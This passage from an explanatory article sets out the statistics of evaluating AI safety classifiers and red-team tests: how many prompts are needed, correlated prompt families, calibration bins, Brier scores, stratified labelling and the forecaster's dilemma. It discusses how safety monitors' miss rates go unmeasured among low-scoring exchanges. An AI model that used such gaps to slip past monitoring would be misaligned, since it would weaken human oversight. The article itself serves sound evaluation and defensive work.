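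*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests that try to provoke harmful replies from AI models. The formulas also apply to a classifier's mistakes. For example, XSTest has 250 safe prompts, and a classifier that flags 1% of such prompts has an 8% chance of flagging none of the 250.

Kaur also shows that prompts written from the same template provide less information than the same number of independent prompts. If prompts come in families of m and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the measured rate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 100 harmful prompts in four families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 3.4, so the 100 prompts provide about as much information as 29 independent ones. If the classifier misses none of them, the upper limit on its miss rate is then about 10% instead of 3%.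 Kaur warns that this is an approximation and recommends modeling the families statistically when the correlation matters.

Comparing two models takes still more data. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that it took a few hundred thousand runs to show that fine-tuning had made one model's failures rarer.

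Scoring the same cases with both classifiers helps, because only the cases on which they disagree then bear on which one misses less. Suppose one classifier misses 1% of harmful cases, and the other catches everything the first one catches plus half of what it misses. About 1,350 shared harmful cases would give the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. This comparison needs only a few totals from the joint table for both classifiers, not estimates of all 199 numbers.

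### Getting by with fewer numbers

The simplest remedy is to use fewer bins. If scores carry no information at all, chance still makes some bins look more harmful than others. With N cases in B bins and a base rate of π, the resolution that chance produces is, on average,

π(1 − π)(B − 1) / N

For 1,000 exchanges at a base rate of 8%, that is 0.0073 with 100 bins, about a fifth of the example classifier's resolution, and 0.0007 with ten bins. But coarse bins lose detail. Merging the example's top two groups would hide the difference between harm rates of 20% and 84%.

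Small bins also make calibration look worse than it is. If ten exchanges have a score of 0.5 and each has a 50% chance of being harmful, the observed harm rate will differ from the score by 12 percentage points on average. With 1,000 exchanges in the bin, the average gap is 1.3 points. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* illustrates the problem with 100 simulated calibration curves, each from 100 hospital patients. The model's probabilities were correct in the simulation, so every departure from perfect calibration was due to chance.

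Isotonic regression chooses its bins from the data, but it can be badly wrong at the ends of the scale. If the highest-scoring exchange in the test set is harmful, the fitted harm rate there is 100%, even if that exchange is the only one in its bin.

Some measures need no bins. Bradley, Hashino and Schwartz (2003), in *Distributions-oriented verification of probability forecasts for small data samples*, show that analysts can calculate most measures of forecast quality from simple averages. The Brier score is an easy case. Because x is always 0 or 1, x² equals x, and so

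Brier score = average of f² − 2 × average of fx + average of x

In the example this is 0.0665 − 2 × 0.0502 + 0.08 = 0.0461, the same as before. Reliability and resolution can't be calculated this way, because they depend on the harm rate at each score.

For such measures, Bradley and colleagues fit a statistical model. An analyst might assume that scores are normally distributed within harmful cases and within harmless cases. Two means, two standard deviations and the base rate then describe the whole joint distribution, no matter how many values the score can take. In their simulations, modelling helped most with rare events and with samples of a few hundred forecasts or fewer, mainly because it reduced bias.

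The model may be wrong in the tail, where strict thresholds lie. A normal distribution puts 0.1% of harmless cases more than 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores follow a heavier-tailed distribution, such as a Student t with five degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, the share is about 0.5%. An operator who relied on the normal model to set a threshold there would get about five times as many false alarms as planned. A test set of a few hundred harmless cases would probably not reveal the mistake.

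### Labelling the cases that matter most

Evaluators can also get more precise estimates from the same number of labels through weighted sampling of the kind that Pinterest uses. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a language model that finds passages about wages in notes of meetings with firms. The researchers divided the passages into ten groups by score and checked 60 from each. This reduced the spread of the estimated recall from 0.034 under random sampling to 0.014, but reduced that of the estimated precision only from 0.045 to 0.036.

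The number of labels saved depends on how well the scores indicate where the mistakes are. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, estimated the error rates of six classifiers of images and tabular data. On images of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen by their method were as informative as about 900 random ones. On breast cancer data, choosing cases by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but dividing the cases into groups first made each label about 1.65 times as informative as a random one.

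This problem is harder for safety classifiers because the most important mistakes are harmful exchanges with low scores. Suppose a million exchanges include 1,000 harmful ones, and a classifier flags 10,000 exchanges, 900 of them harmful, for a recall of 90%. Reviewers label 5,000 of the flagged exchanges and 5,000 of the 990,000 unflagged ones.

They should find about 450 harmful exchanges in the first group, enough to measure precision accurately. In the second group, they have a 60% chance of finding none of the 100 misses, in which case they would estimate recall at 100%. If they find one, it counts as 198 misses, and the estimate drops to 82%. Even after finding none, they could only rule out a recall below about 60%. To estimate recall more precisely, they need another way to find suspicious exchanges among those with low scores, such as a second classifier that makes different mistakes.

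*Amplify, Locate, Estimate* makes rare failures more common by reversing the change that fine-tuning made to a model's outputs. It then measures the raised failure rate and uses it to estimate the normal one. This needs fewer labels, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the relationship between the two rates holds where failures are too rare to check.

### The forecaster's dilemma

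Even when harmful cases are scarce, testing a classifier on them alone is misleading, because a classifier that flags everything would get a perfect score. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem in forecasting. If people judge forecasters only after disasters, a forecaster who predicts disaster every day will look best. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, for example, a court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for not warning the public, though a higher court later acquitted them.

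Lerch and colleagues showed this with a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster knows and a larger part that nobody can predict. An "extremist" takes the skilled forecast and always adds 2.5, two and a half times the standard deviation of the outcomes.

| Forecast | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.64 | 1.35 |
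| Always the long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst overall but the best on extreme outcomes. In most of those outcomes, the unpredictable part was unusually high, so an honest forecast was too low. The effect weakens when events are highly predictable, because a skilled forecaster can then predict the extremes.

The same thing happened with real forecasts of US inflation. When Lerch and colleagues scored only the quarters with the highest inflation, all four of their models appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter.

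A test set made only of harmful prompts creates the same dilemma for safety classifiers. A classifier that flags everything has perfect recall on such a set, so it would have scored higher than Anthropic's monitor on the 1,053 dangerous commands. Probability scores have the same problem, as the Brier scores for the example show.

| Scores | Brier score, 80 harmful exchanges | Brier score, all 1,000 |
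|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.231 | 0.046 |
| Recalibrated | 0.351 | 0.039 |
| Always 1 | 0 | 0.920 |

The ranking on harmful exchanges is the reverse of the ranking on all exchanges. Recalibration appears to make the scores worse on harmful exchanges because it lowers scores that were too high, and a higher score is always better on those exchanges.

Scoring all cases removes the incentive to exaggerate. If an exchange has a probability p of being harmful, the expected Brier score for a score of f is

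p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

which is lowest when f equals p. When only harmful cases count, the second term disappears, and the best score is 1 whatever p is. Between these extremes, a test set that gives harmful cases w times their natural weight makes the best score wp / (wp + 1 − p). With w = 10, an exchange with a 20% chance of harm does best with a score of 71%. Evaluators who add extra harmful cases to a test set therefore have to weight them back down before they calculate a Brier score.

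Recall at a fixed false-positive rate avoids the dilemma because harmless cases set the threshold, so a classifier gains nothing by giving every case the same high score. The AUROC also avoids it because it compares harmful cases with harmless ones.

Evaluators can also safely select which exchanges to test by their scores instead of their outcomes. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir (2012), in *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions*, explain that a subset used to check calibration must not depend on the outcomes, because forecasters don't know them when they make their forecasts. An operator can therefore check whether exchanges that score above 0.8 are as harmful as their scores imply, without examining the others.

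A sample with too few harmful cases rewards a classifier for giving low scores. A random sample of 1,000 exchanges at a base rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of containing no harm, and a classifier that always gives 0 would then get a perfect Brier score. Lerch and colleagues found a similar weakness in scoring rules that give extra weight to extreme outcomes. These rules remain proper, but when a sample contains no extreme outcome, they give a better score to whichever forecaster thought one less likely. In general, they were little better than ordinary rules at telling good forecasts from bad.

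### What a small test set can support

Test data usually support more than one number, though defenders of single measures can argue that a small test set does not. An AUROC combines every case into one estimate, whereas a table of 199 shares from 80 harmful cases would be mostly noise, which readers might mistake for findings. This is a good argument against estimating the full table for two classifiers. The next table gives approximate 95% ranges for the example, treating its 1,000 exchanges as a random sample.

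| Summary | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.913 | 0.88 to 0.95 |
| Recall at a threshold of 0.9 | 52.5% | 42% to 63% |
| False-positive rate at 0.9 | 0.87% | 0.4% to 1.7% |
| Share harmful at a score of 0.05 | 1% | 0.5% to 2.0% |
| Share harmful at 0.4 | 20% | 14% to 27% |
| Share harmful at 0.9 | 84% | 71% to 92% |

These ranges are wide, but they are narrow enough to show that 0.05 and 0.4 are too high as probabilities, because both scores lie above the range for their group's harm rate. They don't show that 0.9 is too high, because it lies inside its group's range. The AUROC alone would not reveal any of this.

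The shortage of harmful cases also makes the AUROC and the Brier score imprecise. About 97% of the variance in the example's AUROC comes from having only 80 harmful exchanges, so labelling more harmless ones would barely help. Using measures of both ranking and calibration, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend testing a medical prediction model on at least 100 patients who had the predicted outcome, and ideally 200 or more. Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino, in *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score*, found that for infrequent events it takes a few hundred forecasts to establish that a forecaster has any skill.

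Recall at a strict false-positive rate is often less certain than the other summaries that its defenders leave out. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception test, about four honest answers determined the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. By contrast, the harm rate at a score of 0.4 in the example is estimated from 150 exchanges.

Reporting more summaries makes it more likely that some will show a difference by chance. If two equally good classifiers are compared on 20 independent measures, one measure on average will show a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. Evaluators can limit this problem by choosing a few summaries before they see the results, and Kaur recommends registering the harm categories and decision criteria in advance.

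Evaluators should also publish the counts behind each summary, so that others can combine results from different tests. If two laboratories each find that a classifier misses none of 100 harmful cases, each can rule out only miss rates above about 3%. If their cases are independent and of the same kind, combining the results lowers that limit to 1.5%.
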